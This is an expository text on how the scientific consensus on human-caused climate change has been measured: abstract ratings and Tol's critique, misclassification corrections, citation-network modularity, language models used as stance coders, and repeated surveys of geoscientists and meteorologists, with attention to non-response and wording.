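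Tol asked the team which rater had produced each rating, and when. The team replied that it had never recorded the times and had promised the raters anonymity under its university's ethics rules. The refusal was defensible, but it means nobody outside the team can check whether one of the twelve most active raters was unusually inclined to rate abstracts as endorsements.

Tol's evidence of inconsistency came from the order of the ratings. Raters saw the abstracts in random order, so the average rating should have stayed roughly constant throughout the project. He calculated the average over every run of 500 consecutive ratings and found that it fell below the expected range 11 percent of the time and above it 13 percent, compared with the 2.5 percent expected by chance in each case. Early ratings leaned towards endorsement and later ones towards rejection.

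Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, objected that the average of the level numbers is the wrong measure. Two abstracts at levels 1 and 5 have the same average as two at level 3, although the first pair is split and the second is unanimous. When the team repeated the test on the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position, that share was outside the expected range only 1.7 percent of the time for runs of 500. Nearly all the variation that Tol had found came from how often raters chose "no position".

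That reply defends the 97.1 percent figure better than the 32.6 percent figure, because it suggests that during the project the raters changed their threshold for deciding that an abstract took a position.

### Who does the endorsing

Tol's breakdown by subject raises a more interesting problem. His figures do not separate out the 40 uncertain abstracts.

| Subject | Endorse | Reject | No position | Share of position-takers |
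|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts | 1,235 | 17 | 4,528 | 98.6% |
| Mitigation | 1,912 | 3 | 1,471 | 99.8% |
| Methods | 580 | 54 | 1,359 | 91.5% |
| Palaeoclimate | 169 | 4 | 612 | 97.7% |

Papers on impacts and mitigation account for 81 percent of the endorsements. They were written mostly by ecologists, engineers, economists and others who rely on the finding that humans are warming the planet but do not test it. Tol therefore described the result as a "vote of confidence" by the wider field in the small group of researchers who study the causes of warming, and he thought such papers should count as neutral. Methods papers, the category that includes basic climate science, account for 54 of the 78 rejections. Counting only methods and palaeoclimate papers lowers the overall consensus figure to 92.8 percent.

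Cook and colleagues replied that reading each abstract is more precise than assigning a position to an entire subject. Their own ratings support this, since they rated 78 percent of the impact papers as taking no position, and Oreskes's rule would have counted all of those as acceptance. Adding the impact and mitigation papers rated as taking no position to the endorsements would raise acceptance from 33 percent of the whole sample to about 83 percent.

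The 92.8 percent doesn't measure agreement among specialists in attribution either. "Methods" includes work such as measuring the thickness of polar ice by radar, and most methods papers took no position. The team said that someone could survey attribution papers separately, and quoted a blog comment in which Tol himself said that papers testing the cause of the warming "almost unanimously" find that humans played a dominant role. But an outsider who hears that 97 percent of papers agree may well think, wrongly, that the volunteers counted thousands of separate investigations into the cause.

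### The correction to 91 percent

Tol's best-known number is an estimate of what the result would be without rating errors. He began with the 33 percent of abstracts on which the first two raters disagreed. If raters make errors at random, and an error is equally likely to fall on any of the six wrong levels, each rater must be wrong 18.5 percent of the time to produce that much disagreement. They will make the same error on 0.6 percent of abstracts, and nobody will notice. Their other errors cause disagreements, which go to discussion or to a third rater. If those decisions are also wrong 18.5 percent of the time, they leave errors in another 6.1 percent of abstracts (0.33 × 0.185), for a total of 6.7 percent, or about 800 abstracts.

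To reassign these 800 abstracts, Tol looked at how ratings had changed when the raters settled their disagreements. On balance, they had moved up the scale, towards rejection. He applied the same pattern of changes to the remaining errors at every level, which lowered the share of endorsements from 98 percent (excluding the uncertain group) to 91 percent.

The mistake is applying one pattern to every level. A typical correction moved an abstract from level 3 (implicit endorsement) to level 4 (no position). The same one-step move turns a level 4 abstract into a level 5 (implicit rejection). Because about a hundred times as many abstracts took no position as rejected the consensus, moving even a few percent of them adds more rejections than there were originally. Cook and colleagues calculated that the correction turns 293 no-position abstracts into rejections and raises total rejections from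 78 to 379. With 4,025 endorsements, the endorsement rate becomes 4,025 / 4,404, or 91.4 percent.

The rating records show that when raters moved an abstract out of "no position", 98 percent of the changes were to endorsement and 2 percent to rejection. Tol had assumed 45 and 55 percent in his correction. Settling the disagreements had removed 281 endorsements and 32 rejections. Because this was a larger fraction of the rejections, the share of endorsements rose from 96.6 to 97.1 percent. When the team applied the 6.7 percent error rate using the changes that had actually occurred, they got a share of 97.2 percent.

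They also pointed out that Tol had not identified any of the roughly 300 extra rejections. The sample of 1,000 abstracts with no stated position is further evidence against those rejections. If 293 of the 7,970 such abstracts had been rejections, the sample should have contained about 37, and the people who reread it for statements of uncertainty would have had to overlook them all. Those readers belonged to the same team, so this is not an independent check, but anyone can search the published list for the missing papers.

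Tol published *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016) in the journal that had rejected his first critique. He still wanted tests for differences between raters and an explanation of how the team had kept raters from looking up extra information about the papers. But he now wrote that clarifying such points would "establish it as our best estimate of the consensus".

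### Correcting for misclassification

Tol was right that coding errors can distort a percentage close to 100, even though his correction was wrong. The effect is easiest to see if we ignore the uncertain and silent abstracts and consider only endorsements and rejections. Let r be the true share of rejections, meaning the share a perfect reader would find. Let s and t be the shares of true rejections and true endorsements, respectively, that the coders classify correctly. The misclassification rates are then 1 − s for rejections and 1 − t for endorsements.

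The observed share of rejections, q, has two parts. One consists of real rejections that the coders caught, and the other of endorsements that they mistook for rejections:

q = r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − t)

Solving for r gives:

r = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. In Cook's data q is about 1.9 percent. If the coders caught 90 percent of the rejections and coded 99 percent of the endorsements correctly, the true share of rejections is (0.019 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.89, or about 1 percent. Just over half of the 78 rejections would then be misread endorsements. The table shows the result for other values.

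| | t = 1.00 | t = 0.99 | t = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.9 | 2.1% | 1.0% | −0.1% |
| s = 0.5 | 3.8% | 1.8% | −0.2% |
| s = 0.2 | 9.5% | 4.7% | −0.6% |

The last column shows a negative share of papers when t is 0.98, which is impossible, so t must have been higher. If the raters had mistaken 2 percent of endorsements for rejections, those mistakes alone would have produced more rejections than they recorded. Allowing for some chance variation, they must have avoided this mistake on at least 98.1 percent of endorsements. Their initial disagreement rate of 33 percent must therefore have come mostly from disagreements about whether an abstract took a position at all or how explicit it was, and seldom from confusing endorsement with rejection.

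This is a problem for Tol's correction, which applies a 6.7 percent error rate equally to every kind of mistake. For the true share of rejections to be about 9 percent, the coders would have had to miss roughly four out of five rejections while hardly ever misreading an endorsement. Only a strong bias would produce such lopsided errors, and neither the self-ratings nor the rating records show one.

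The formula also poses a problem for Cook's team, who put the consensus at 97 percent, plus or minus one point. That margin depends on s, and disagreements between raters are a poor guide to s because they do not include rejections that both raters missed. The self-ratings allow a rough estimate. About 11 papers that their authors called rejections had abstracts coded as endorsing, and at most 12 had abstracts coded as rejecting, so s is at most 12/23, or about 0.5. The true share of rejections would then be between zero and 3.8 percent. The upper end is twice the observed share, but would still leave endorsement at about 96 percent. This estimate is based on few papers. It also compares abstracts with full texts, so some of the apparent misses may be papers whose doubts appear only in the body.

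The estimate could be improved without rating all 12,000 abstracts again. Rereading the 78 rejections would show how many are really endorsements. To look for missed rejections, people who doubt the consensus could read a random 1,000 of the 3,896 abstracts rated as endorsing it. If they found none, the full 3,896 would probably contain no more than about 12.

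## Citation networks and automatic coding of papers

At least two of Cook's volunteers read each of nearly 12,000 abstracts, and critics still suspected that the volunteers' own opinions had affected the result. Two other approaches need fewer human readers. One uses only the record of which papers cite which, and the other uses software to read the text.

### Measuring how far a literature splits

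The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed the citation method in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010). They reasoned that a literature in dispute divides into groups of papers that mostly cite their own side. Once researchers settle the question, they cite a common core of work and move on to new problems, so the divisions account for less of the network's overall structure.

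*Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) gives the fullest description of the procedure, which it applies to research on the children of same-sex couples. After a keyword search, adams and Light linked any two papers in the results if one cited the other. They then divided the network into overlapping periods, each about as long as the typical age of a cited paper at the time, and calculated each period's modularity, a score that is high when the papers fall into separate groups. Following Shwed and Bearman, they interpreted a sharp fall in modularity to a lasting low level as the formation of a consensus.

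In its standard form, which ignores the direction of citations, modularity is:

Q = sum over all groups of [ L / m − (D / 2m)² ]

Here m is the number of citations in the whole network, and L is the number that link two papers in a given group, so L / m is the share of all citations that stay inside that group. D is the number of citations that the group's papers make or receive, counting each citation inside the group twice because both of its ends are there. Since m citations have 2m ends, D / 2m is the group's share of all the ends. Squaring this gives the share of citations expected to fall inside the group if every paper kept its number of citations but they linked papers at random. Q is the actual share minus the expected share, summed over all the groups.

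Suppose a literature has 100 citations and two groups of equal size, A and B. Each group then has half of the citation ends, so the share of citations expected within each group by chance is 0.5² = 0.25.

| Citations within A | Within B | Between A and B | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40 |
| 35 | 35 | 30 | 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.20 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 2 × (0.25 − 0.25) = 0 |

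Q can range from −0.5 to 1. *Clusters*, a set of sociology lecture slides, illustrates the method with two hypothetical literatures, one in rivalry with a Q of 0.5 and one in consensus with a Q of 0.05.

The software finds the groups of papers itself by searching for a division with a high Q, and different search methods find different divisions. In the same slides, four methods give scores from 0.37 to 0.47 for one small network, the characters of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. The score also depends on the size of the network, so adams and Light scaled it by the logarithm of the number of papers. A single value of Q therefore means little, and the evidence for consensus comes from how Q changes over time.

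### When the climate literature closed up

Shwed and Bearman tested the method on six claims that scientists now treat as settled, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They then applied it to two claims they regarded as still contested, that mobile phones are linked to cancer and that vaccines are linked to autism.

Shwed and Bearman described three patterns in a later article, *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012). Climate research followed a "spiral", in which researchers quickly settled one question and moved on to others it raised. Smoking research in the 1950s was "cyclical" and kept returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism was "flat", because scientists were responding to outside criticism that Shwed and Bearman considered irrelevant.

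According to adams and Light, the sharp fall in the climate literature's modularity ended shortly before the IPCC's 1995 report, and the score had been low for years by the 2007 report. By this measure, the consensus formed in roughly the first half of the 1990s, which fits Oreskes's finding of no rejections in abstracts from 1993 onwards.

The citation record doesn't include the claims that scientists agree on. It therefore can't show whether climate scientists in the early 1990s agreed that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, some of it, or something else entirely. The IPCC did not attribute most of the warming to greenhouse gases until 2001. For the same reason, adams and Light had to read the most-cited papers from four periods to find out that researchers on same-sex parenting had agreed that the children fared no differently from others.

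The date also depends on the sampling frame. Adams and Light's search had returned irrelevant work, such as studies of same-sex twins, so they repeated the analysis on smaller networks built outwards from the papers cited in court briefs and a paediatricians' statement. The fall appeared in every version, but it came later in the networks closest to those core papers. A narrower search could shift the date for the climate consensus in the same way.

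### Camps or topics

Suppose that, in the first row of the table above, group A studies glaciers and group B studies crop yields, and everyone in both accepts that humans are warming the planet. Q is 0.40, so the method would indicate a dispute where there is none. If A and B were instead rival camps that constantly cited each other to disagree, their citations could look like the last row, where Q is 0.

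In *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) argued that both errors are likely in practice. They examined the vocabulary of each group in the smoking literature and found that the groups looked like specialised subfields rather than opposing sides, with subjects such as breast cancer, cervical cancer and particular genes.

Bruggeman and colleagues illustrated the second error with a Dutch newspaper debate about the integration of minorities, in which a researcher had coded writers' references to other people as positive, neutral or negative. The software found several groups organised by theme when they treated positive and negative references alike, but two large camps when they distinguished them. One camp argued against the stigmatisation of minorities, and the other warned about mass migration and radical Islam. The camps referred to each other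 often, mostly with hostility. Scientists criticise each other less than newspaper columnists do, but making a small proportion of links negative was enough to change the groups in a scientific network. Bruggeman and colleagues had to choose those links at random, because nobody had recorded which citations were critical. The test shows that the groups are sensitive to negative citations, but it does not show that Shwed and Bearman had the wrong trend for any particular claim.

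Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of the groups. They also objected that sorting citations into friendly and hostile ones requires expert judgment, which their method was designed to avoid. Avoiding it is an advantage, given the suspicion that Cook's volunteers attracted, but the reply leaves open why a fall in Q should mean agreement if the groups are not rival camps. The main evidence that it does is that Q behaved as expected for claims already known to be settled. However, Q can also change for other reasons. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* traced modularity in two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, linking papers that shared references. Modularity rose as research communities separated, apart from a sharp drop in the late 1990s when the journals began labelling articles by discipline. The new labels are unlikely to have changed how much researchers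 agreed about HIV.

Shwed's smoking case raises the same doubt. The project's grant summary on Grantome reports surprisingly high contestation over smoking and cancer in the 1970s and traces it to scientists who were developing a safer cigarette. These scientists had presumably accepted that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous, so at least part of the split may have been a new line of research rather than a dispute about the cause of cancer.

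Even a perfect measure of modularity (Q) would not show the level of consensus, because Q is not a percentage of papers or people. It can also miss a small minority entirely. If the scientists who reject a claim are scattered among other researchers, Q will be low whether they make up 1 percent of the field or 5 percent.

### Language models as raters

Sorting papers by stance still requires people or software to read them. Researchers trained early classifiers on hand-labelled passages and used them to detect contrarian claims about climate change, mainly on blogs and think-tank websites. They later fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, for similar work. Such claims are common and often blunt on those sites, but rare and usually hedged in scientific abstracts.

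A researcher can give a current language model the written coding rules and an abstract and ask it to choose a category, much as Cook's web page did with volunteers. The model can also read the whole paper at little extra cost. That could make a large difference, because when scientists rated their own papers for Cook's study, they rated more than half of those whose abstracts took no position as endorsing human-caused warming.

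The closest test of this kind of stance coding comes from cognitive science. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) studied cognitive scientists who use Bayesian models, which describe how to update beliefs on new evidence. Some of these scientists think the brain works this way, while others treat the models only as useful mathematics. They seldom state which view they hold, so the task resembles coding implicit endorsement. The team wrote a codebook, had an expert rate a set of quotations for reference, and refined the instructions for three language models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

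On quotations not used in that refinement, the reliability score was 0.76. This score combines an intraclass correlation of 0.79, which counts near misses as partial agreement, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does. The three models then rated 6,858 quotations from 210 articles, and their ratings agreed with one another about as closely. When the researchers combined the ratings for each article, any two models ranked the articles almost identically, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97.

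These are good results for a difficult judgment, but the reference ratings came from one expert, and the models' ratings are not independent. The models learned from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes, as Cook's volunteers may have done.

Human coders are also an uncertain standard. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), a language model identified the AI methods mentioned in abstracts, and five people coded 911 of the abstracts as a check. Agreement was 0.58 both between the people and the model (kappa) and among the people themselves (alpha). Since the coders also disagreed with one another, their disagreement with the model is weak evidence that the model was wrong.

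Results can be much worse when the categories are finer. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) tested whether models could sort climate statements into the IPCC's four levels of confidence. The best accuracy was 51 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing. The models included GPT-4.5-preview, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the figure is a poor guide to current performance. Rare concepts may be a more lasting problem. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that models may struggle with concepts that seldom appear in their training data. It therefore includes a test on "climate securitization" (treating climate change as a security threat), in which human coders and models follow the same written instructions.

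A consensus figure still depends on researchers' choices when papers are read more accurately. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to map opinion on what causes high-temperature superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in certain materials at unusually high temperatures. The answer varied with the family of materials and the period, and changed again when the researchers accounted for citations and methods.

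### When rejections are rare

A reliability score averaged over all papers is a poor measure of how well a model codes the papers that matter most to a consensus figure. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 abstracts are true rejections, and that a model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900. Only 90 of the 1,089 abstracts it flags are then true rejections.

| | True rejections | Other abstracts | Total |
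|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as rejection | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

The model classifies about 99 percent of the abstracts correctly, but it flags about eleven times as many abstracts as there are rejections, and only 8 percent of those it flags are rejections. A model that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate but would find no rejections.

The false flags can noticeably lower the consensus figure. Suppose that 33,000 of the abstracts endorse the proposition and the rest, apart from the 100 rejections, take no position. Among abstracts that take a position, the true share of endorsements is 33,000 / 33,100, or 99.7 percent. If the false flags are spread evenly, 330 fall on endorsements and 669 on abstracts that take no position, and the measured share is 32,670 / (32,670 + 1,089), or 96.8 percent. Most of the false flags fall on abstracts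 that take no position because there are so many of them, which is also why Tol's correction created so many rejections.

The misclassification formula in the previous section could in principle correct the total, but at such low rates a tiny error in the assumed accuracy greatly changes the result. Assuming that the model coded 99.2 percent of the other abstracts correctly, rather than 99.0 percent, would more than triple the estimated number of rejections.

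It is safer for people to read all 1,089 flagged abstracts. In *When AI Meets Science*, researchers took about 0.55 minutes per abstract on their simpler task. At that speed, one person could read the flagged abstracts in about ten hours, while reading all 100,000 would take more than 900 hours.

Checking only the flagged papers would introduce a new bias, because the readers could remove false rejections but never add missed ones, so every correction would raise the consensus figure. They therefore also need to read a sample of the unflagged papers. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of the ten missed rejections in this example. Finding none would show, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than about 300 remained among the 98,911 unflagged papers. Even with 300 more rejections, endorsement among papers that take a position would be about 98.8 percent. A modest sample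 can therefore show that the percentage is close to correct, though it can't establish the exact number of dissenting papers.

Researchers can also lower the threshold for flagging papers, which leaves them more to read. *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening* used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to estimate the probability that each of almost 12,000 records was relevant to a review of electric vehicle charging. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model missed no relevant papers but saved only half of the manual screening time. A stricter cutoff, which might miss up to 5 percent of the relevant papers, saved three-quarters of the time.

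Such scores can also improve the sample of unflagged papers. Missed rejections are more likely to score just below the cutoff than far below it, so people can read a larger fraction of the abstracts in that range and give each one correspondingly less weight in the estimate. They should read flagged and unflagged abstracts mixed, without the model's labels, because they may copy labels they can see.

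## The two-question survey behind "97 percent of climate specialists"

Counting papers does not show what their authors believe, but researchers can ask them directly. In April 2008 Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, a master's student at the University of Illinois at Chicago, emailed a two-minute questionnaire to 10,257 Earth scientists. It grew out of one that Peter Doran had given his introductory geology class, and he and Zimmerman published the main results in January 2009. Zimmerman's thesis, *The Consensus on the Consensus* (2008), contains the full questionnaire and many figures that the two-page article omits.

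The two largest American societies of geologists and geophysicists refused to share their membership lists, so Zimmerman scanned a printed directory of geoscience departments. It covered university faculty and researchers at government surveys and laboratories, but not geologists in private industry. She received 3,146 usable replies, a response rate of 30.7 percent. About 90 percent of the replies came from US institutions, and only about 5 percent came from climate scientists.

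The first question was whether mean global temperatures had "generally risen, fallen, or remained relatively constant" compared with "pre-1800's levels". The second was whether "human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures", with the choices yes, no and not sure. In the published results, 90 percent of respondents answered "risen" to the first question and 82 percent answered "yes" to the second.

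### Why 75 of 77 and not 79

The specialists were the 79 respondents who gave climate science as their area of expertise and had written more than half of their peer-reviewed papers from the previous five years on climate change. On the first question, 76 answered "risen", one "fallen" and two "relatively constant". On the second, 75 of 77 (97.4 percent) answered "yes", one "no" and one "not sure".

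The two people missing from the second question's total thought temperatures had stayed constant. The questionnaire skipped the second question for anyone who gave that answer, presumably because there was no change to explain. This removed likely dissenters from the denominator. If both count as not agreeing, the result is 75 of 79, or 94.9 percent.

The skipped question matters more for other groups. The published article gave 47 percent agreement among economic geologists, who study coal, oil and metals, and 64 percent among meteorologists. The 47 percent figure is 48 of all 103 economic geologists in the survey, whereas the thesis gives 54.5 percent because it leaves out those who skipped the question. The article therefore counted people who skipped the question in the denominator for its most sceptical group but not for its specialists. The table gives both percentages for each group,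 with some counts worked back from Zimmerman's percentages.

| Group | Size | Saw question 2 | Answered yes | Share of those who saw it | Share of whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic geologists | 103 | 88 | 48 | 54.5% | 46.6% |
| Meteorologists | 36 | 36 | 23 | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| All climate scientists | 144 | 140 | 124 | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| Climate specialists | 79 | 77 | 75 | 97.4% | 94.9% |

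The gap between specialists and economic geologists is wide on either basis.

The 82 percent figure for all respondents is slightly wrong because it is the unweighted average of 83.8 percent for Americans and 80.4 percent for everyone else. Zimmerman's other overall percentages are also midway between the two groups. Since nine in ten respondents were American, the average should have been weighted by group size, which gives about 83.5 percent of those who saw the question, or roughly 79 percent of all respondents.

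### Is 79 people too few?

Critics often object that a claim about the world's climate scientists rests on 79 people. A small sample does make a percentage less certain, and a confidence interval measures by how much. The usual textbook formula works badly near 100 percent, and here its upper limit would be 101 percent. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share p among n people it is:

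[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95 percent confidence interval for 75 of 77 is 91 to 99 percent, and for 75 of 79 it is 88 to 98 percent. The sample is too small to justify quoting the result to a decimal place, but chance is very unlikely to make a divided field look nearly unanimous. If only 80 percent of specialists agreed, the probability of getting at least 75 yeses from 77 randomly chosen specialists would be about 1 in 140,000.

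All of this treats the 77 as a random sample, but Zimmerman wrote to everyone in the directory who had an email address, and those people chose whether to reply.

### The specialists who did not reply

Nobody knows how many specialists were invited. If the 77 who replied represent the overall response rate of 30.7 percent, about 251 were invited (77 / 0.307) and 174 did not answer. The true share of yes answers among all 251 would be 30 percent (75/251) if all 174 would have said no, and 99 percent (249/251) if all would have said yes. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the people who didn't answer would have responded.

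Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that election pollsters should routinely report this kind of uncertainty. The usual margin of error covers only random sampling error, and they would replace it with a "total margin of error" based on the largest error that sampling and non-response could produce together. They also show how to use partial knowledge that narrows the range of views non-respondents might hold.

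The same approach can be applied here. If b is the share of silent specialists who would have said yes, then:

True share = 0.307 × 0.974 + 0.693 × b

| Assumed agreement among silent specialists | b | True share |
|---|---|---|
| None of them agree | 0% | 30% |
| Same as the economic geologists who replied | 54.5% | 68% |
| Same as climate scientists outside the specialist group | 78% | 84% |
| Same as the specialists who replied | 97.4% | 97% |
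| All of them agree | 100% | 99% |

The second row is already a pessimistic guess, because it assumes that climate specialists who did not reply were as doubtful as respondents in the survey's most sceptical discipline. Under that assumption, two-thirds of specialists still agree.

Another way to narrow the range is to compare the response rates that each level of true agreement would require. If only 50 percent of the specialists agreed, about 60 percent of those who agreed must have replied, but fewer than 2 percent of those who didn't agree. If 80 percent agreed, the rates would be 37 and 4 percent. Gaps that large seem unlikely for a two-minute questionnaire, but smaller ones are plausible. If those who agreed were twice as likely to reply as those who didn't agree, the true figure would be about 95 percent.

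The invitation said that the subject was climate change and "the existence of a scientific consensus", so people's opinions may well have affected whether they took part. Zimmerman received more than 500 emails. People who declined most often said they didn't know enough about climate research or weren't geoscientists. Others said they never answered surveys, or thought surveys were a poor way to study a complicated question. Specialists would not have declined for lack of knowledge, so they may have replied more often than average. If half of them replied, only 154 specialists received the invitation, and the lowest possible share rises from 30 to 49 percent.

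One reader, Roland Granqvist, raised the response rate in a comment on the article. Doran and Zimmerman (2009), in *Reply to Comments on “Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change”*, answered that the rate was typical for a survey of this type. That is true, but a survey with a typical response rate can still have a biased sample of respondents.

### "Significant contributing factor"

Helsdon (2009), in *Further Comment on “Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change”*, pointed out a mismatch in the wording of the second question. The article opened with a poll on whether Americans thought scientists saw human activity as a "major cause" of warming, but the survey asked scientists about a "significant contributing factor". The second phrase is the weaker claim. The article's comparison with the public has the same problem, because its 58 percent figure comes from a Gallup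 question that asked whether warming was due more to human activity than to natural changes.

The word "significant" also lowered the measured agreement. Many of the 11 percent who chose "not sure" wrote that they believed humans were a factor but didn't know how large. The result doesn't count these respondents as agreeing. A later section compares agreement under stronger wordings.

### Choosing the specialists

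Picking out the most specialised respondents was not circular, because neither of the two conditions mentions the cause of warming and a specialist was free to answer no. Zimmerman also looked up the publications of the 267 or so people who claimed that most of their recent papers were on climate change, and rejected about 24 of the claims without looking at how those people had answered the other questions.

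Selection could still have affected the result. Scientists who think the human effect is trivial may be less inclined to spend their careers on it, and Benny Peiser, whose recount of Oreskes's abstracts appears above, had argued that journals turned dissenters away. Zimmerman presented her survey as an answer to Peiser's charge, because she had invited scientists whether or not they published. That defence works for the 82 percent but not for the 97 percent, because someone whom the journals had shut out could not have qualified as a specialist.

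The thesis allows a partial check on the effect of the publishing condition. Among all 144 self-described climate scientists, regardless of publishing record, 88.6 percent of those who saw the question said yes. Excluding the 77 specialists leaves 63 who saw it, of whom 49 said yes, seven said no and seven weren't sure. The publishing condition therefore raises the figure by about nine percentage points. The survey can't show whether the 14 who didn't say yes knew less about the evidence or had been pushed to the edge of the field. Later attempts to grade expertise by citations face the same difficulty.

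Respondents' guesses about their colleagues are one sign that opinions on this subject don't come from the evidence alone. When asked what share of fellow geoscientists thought humans were contributing to climate change, respondents who had said yes themselves guessed 84 percent on average, which was about right, while those who had said no guessed 46 percent.

### Meteorologists in 2012

For *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming* (2014), Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues ran a modified version of the survey among professional members of the American Meteorological Society. Starting at the end of December 2011, they emailed 7,062 valid addresses, and 1,854 people (26.3 percent) replied. Members who thought warming was happening could attribute it mostly to humans, mostly to nature or equally to both, or say that scientists didn't yet know enough. A follow-up email asked this last group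 whether humans had contributed at all.

| Expertise | Main subject of publications | Respondents | Mostly human | At least some human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science | Climate change | 124 | 78% | 93% |
| Climate science | Other subjects | 82 | 71% | 93% |
| Climate science | None published | 26 | 38% | 65% |
| Meteorology and atmospheric science | Climate change | 61 | 61% | 79% |
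| Meteorology and atmospheric science | Other subjects | 501 | 57% | 78% |
| Meteorology and atmospheric science | None published | 641 | 35% | 59% |
| All respondents | All | 1,821 | 52% | 73% |

The last column adds those who answered "mostly" or "equally" human to those who confirmed some human role in the follow-up. The 93 percent in the first row is the nearest equivalent to the 97 percent of 2009, and with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The 78 percent from the same people probably understates their agreement with the IPCC, because the question covered the past 150 years, while the IPCC's finding of a dominant human influence applied only from the middle of the 20th century. Six members wrote in to say they would have answered differently about the past 50 years.

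Stenhouse and colleagues acknowledged that non-response might have skewed their results. Sceptical members might have ignored the survey because they felt unwelcome in the society, or answered it because they wanted to be heard. The researchers judged their sample "quite similar" to that of a 2005 membership survey, which is generous, since 59 percent of their respondents were at least 50 and only 33 percent of the earlier ones were over 50. Even a closer match on age wouldn't have shown what the members who didn't respond thought about the climate.

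Stenhouse and colleagues also tested what predicted members' views. Members with more expertise were more likely to blame humans, but political ideology was a stronger predictor, and the strongest was how much agreement a member thought existed among climate scientists. The researchers could not tell whether members were following what they took to be the consensus or assuming that others shared their own view. Either could also be true of the respondents behind Zimmerman's figures of 84 and 46 percent.

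### The 2019 repeat

A decade later, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) surveyed the original population again for *Consensus revisited*. They invited 10,929 geoscientists at academic and research institutions and received 2,780 replies, or 25 percent. Respondents counted as agreeing if they said that the Earth was getting warmer *mostly* because of human activity, a stronger claim than in 2009. Of the 2,548 people who answered that question, 91.1 percent agreed, according to the Louisiana State University press release *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*. Agreement was 84.1 percent among economic geologists and 91 percent among meteorologists.

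Myers and colleagues counted respondents' climate publications independently instead of relying on their own claims. Of the 153 climate experts confirmed this way, 98.7 percent agreed. Agreement was 100 percent among those who had published at least 20 climate papers between 2015 and 2019.

In the press release, Doran said the consensus had increased "across the board". The rise among non-specialists is large and hard to explain away, particularly because the claim they were asked about had become stronger. There is little evidence of a rise among specialists. In the later survey, 98.7 percent of 153 specialists agreed and two disagreed, while in 2009 two of 77 had not said yes. The Wilson interval for the later figure runs from 95 to nearly 100 percent and overlaps the interval for the earlier one.

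A second survey with a similar response rate doesn't remove the doubt about non-respondents, because the same kind of people may have stayed silent both times. But the doubt is less serious because agreement outside the specialist group was higher in 2019. If specialists replied at the overall rate, and those who didn't reply were only as convinced as the economic geologists who did, the true share of specialists who agreed would be 88 percent in 2019, compared with 68 percent in 2009.

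## Questionnaires repeated over decades

Repeating a survey can show whether the share of scientists who accept a claim is changing, and whether agreement on other claims changes with it. The longest such series comes from Dennis Bray, a sociologist, and Hans von Storch, a climate researcher, who worked at a research centre in Geesthacht, Germany. They surveyed climate scientists in 1996, 2003, 2008, 2013 and the winter of 2015–16.

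A difference between two rounds of a questionnaire reflects a change of opinion only if the method stays the same. The question must present the same claim, or at least not one that is easier to accept. The answer scale must keep its labels and direction, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. The sampling frame must cover the same kinds of people, and similar proportions of each kind must reply. Repeated surveys of AI researchers must meet the same conditions.

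The last condition is the hardest to check. If w is the share of replies that come from specialists, a is the agreement among them and b is the agreement among everyone else, then:

Overall agreement = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Agreement can rise between rounds of a survey without anyone changing their mind, because the mix of respondents can change. If 90 percent of specialists and 50 percent of other respondents agree, an increase in the specialists' share of replies from 30 to 70 percent raises overall agreement from 62 to 78 percent. A panel, which questions the same people each time, would avoid this. Bray and von Storch never intended to run a panel, and each of their rounds drew a new set of respondents.

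### Five rounds and five samples

For the first round, Bray and von Storch mailed questionnaires in the local language to scientists in five countries (*The Perspectives of Climate Scientists on Global Climate Change*, 2007). They took the American and Canadian names from a mailing list and most of the German names from the German Meteorological Society. Later rounds were online and in English.

In 2008 Bray and von Storch emailed people on three lists: authors in leading climate journals, people whose papers were in Oreskes's count, and staff of research institutes. *CliSci2008* (Bray and von Storch, 2010) gives response rates of 27 percent for the journal authors, 10 percent for the Oreskes list and 19 percent for institute staff, so the combined result leans towards the journal authors. *A survey of the perceptions of climate scientists 2013* (Bray and von Storch, 2014) added IPCC contributors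 and a climate mailing list. *The Bray and von Storch 5th International Survey of Climate Scientists 2015/2016* (Bray and von Storch, 2016) used updated versions of the same lists.

| Round | Invitation | Replies | Response rate | From the US | From Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Post | 546 | about 40% | 27% | 42% |
| 2003 | Public notices | 558 | unknown | 67% | 10% |
| 2008 | Email to three lists | 375 | 18% | 39% | 16% |
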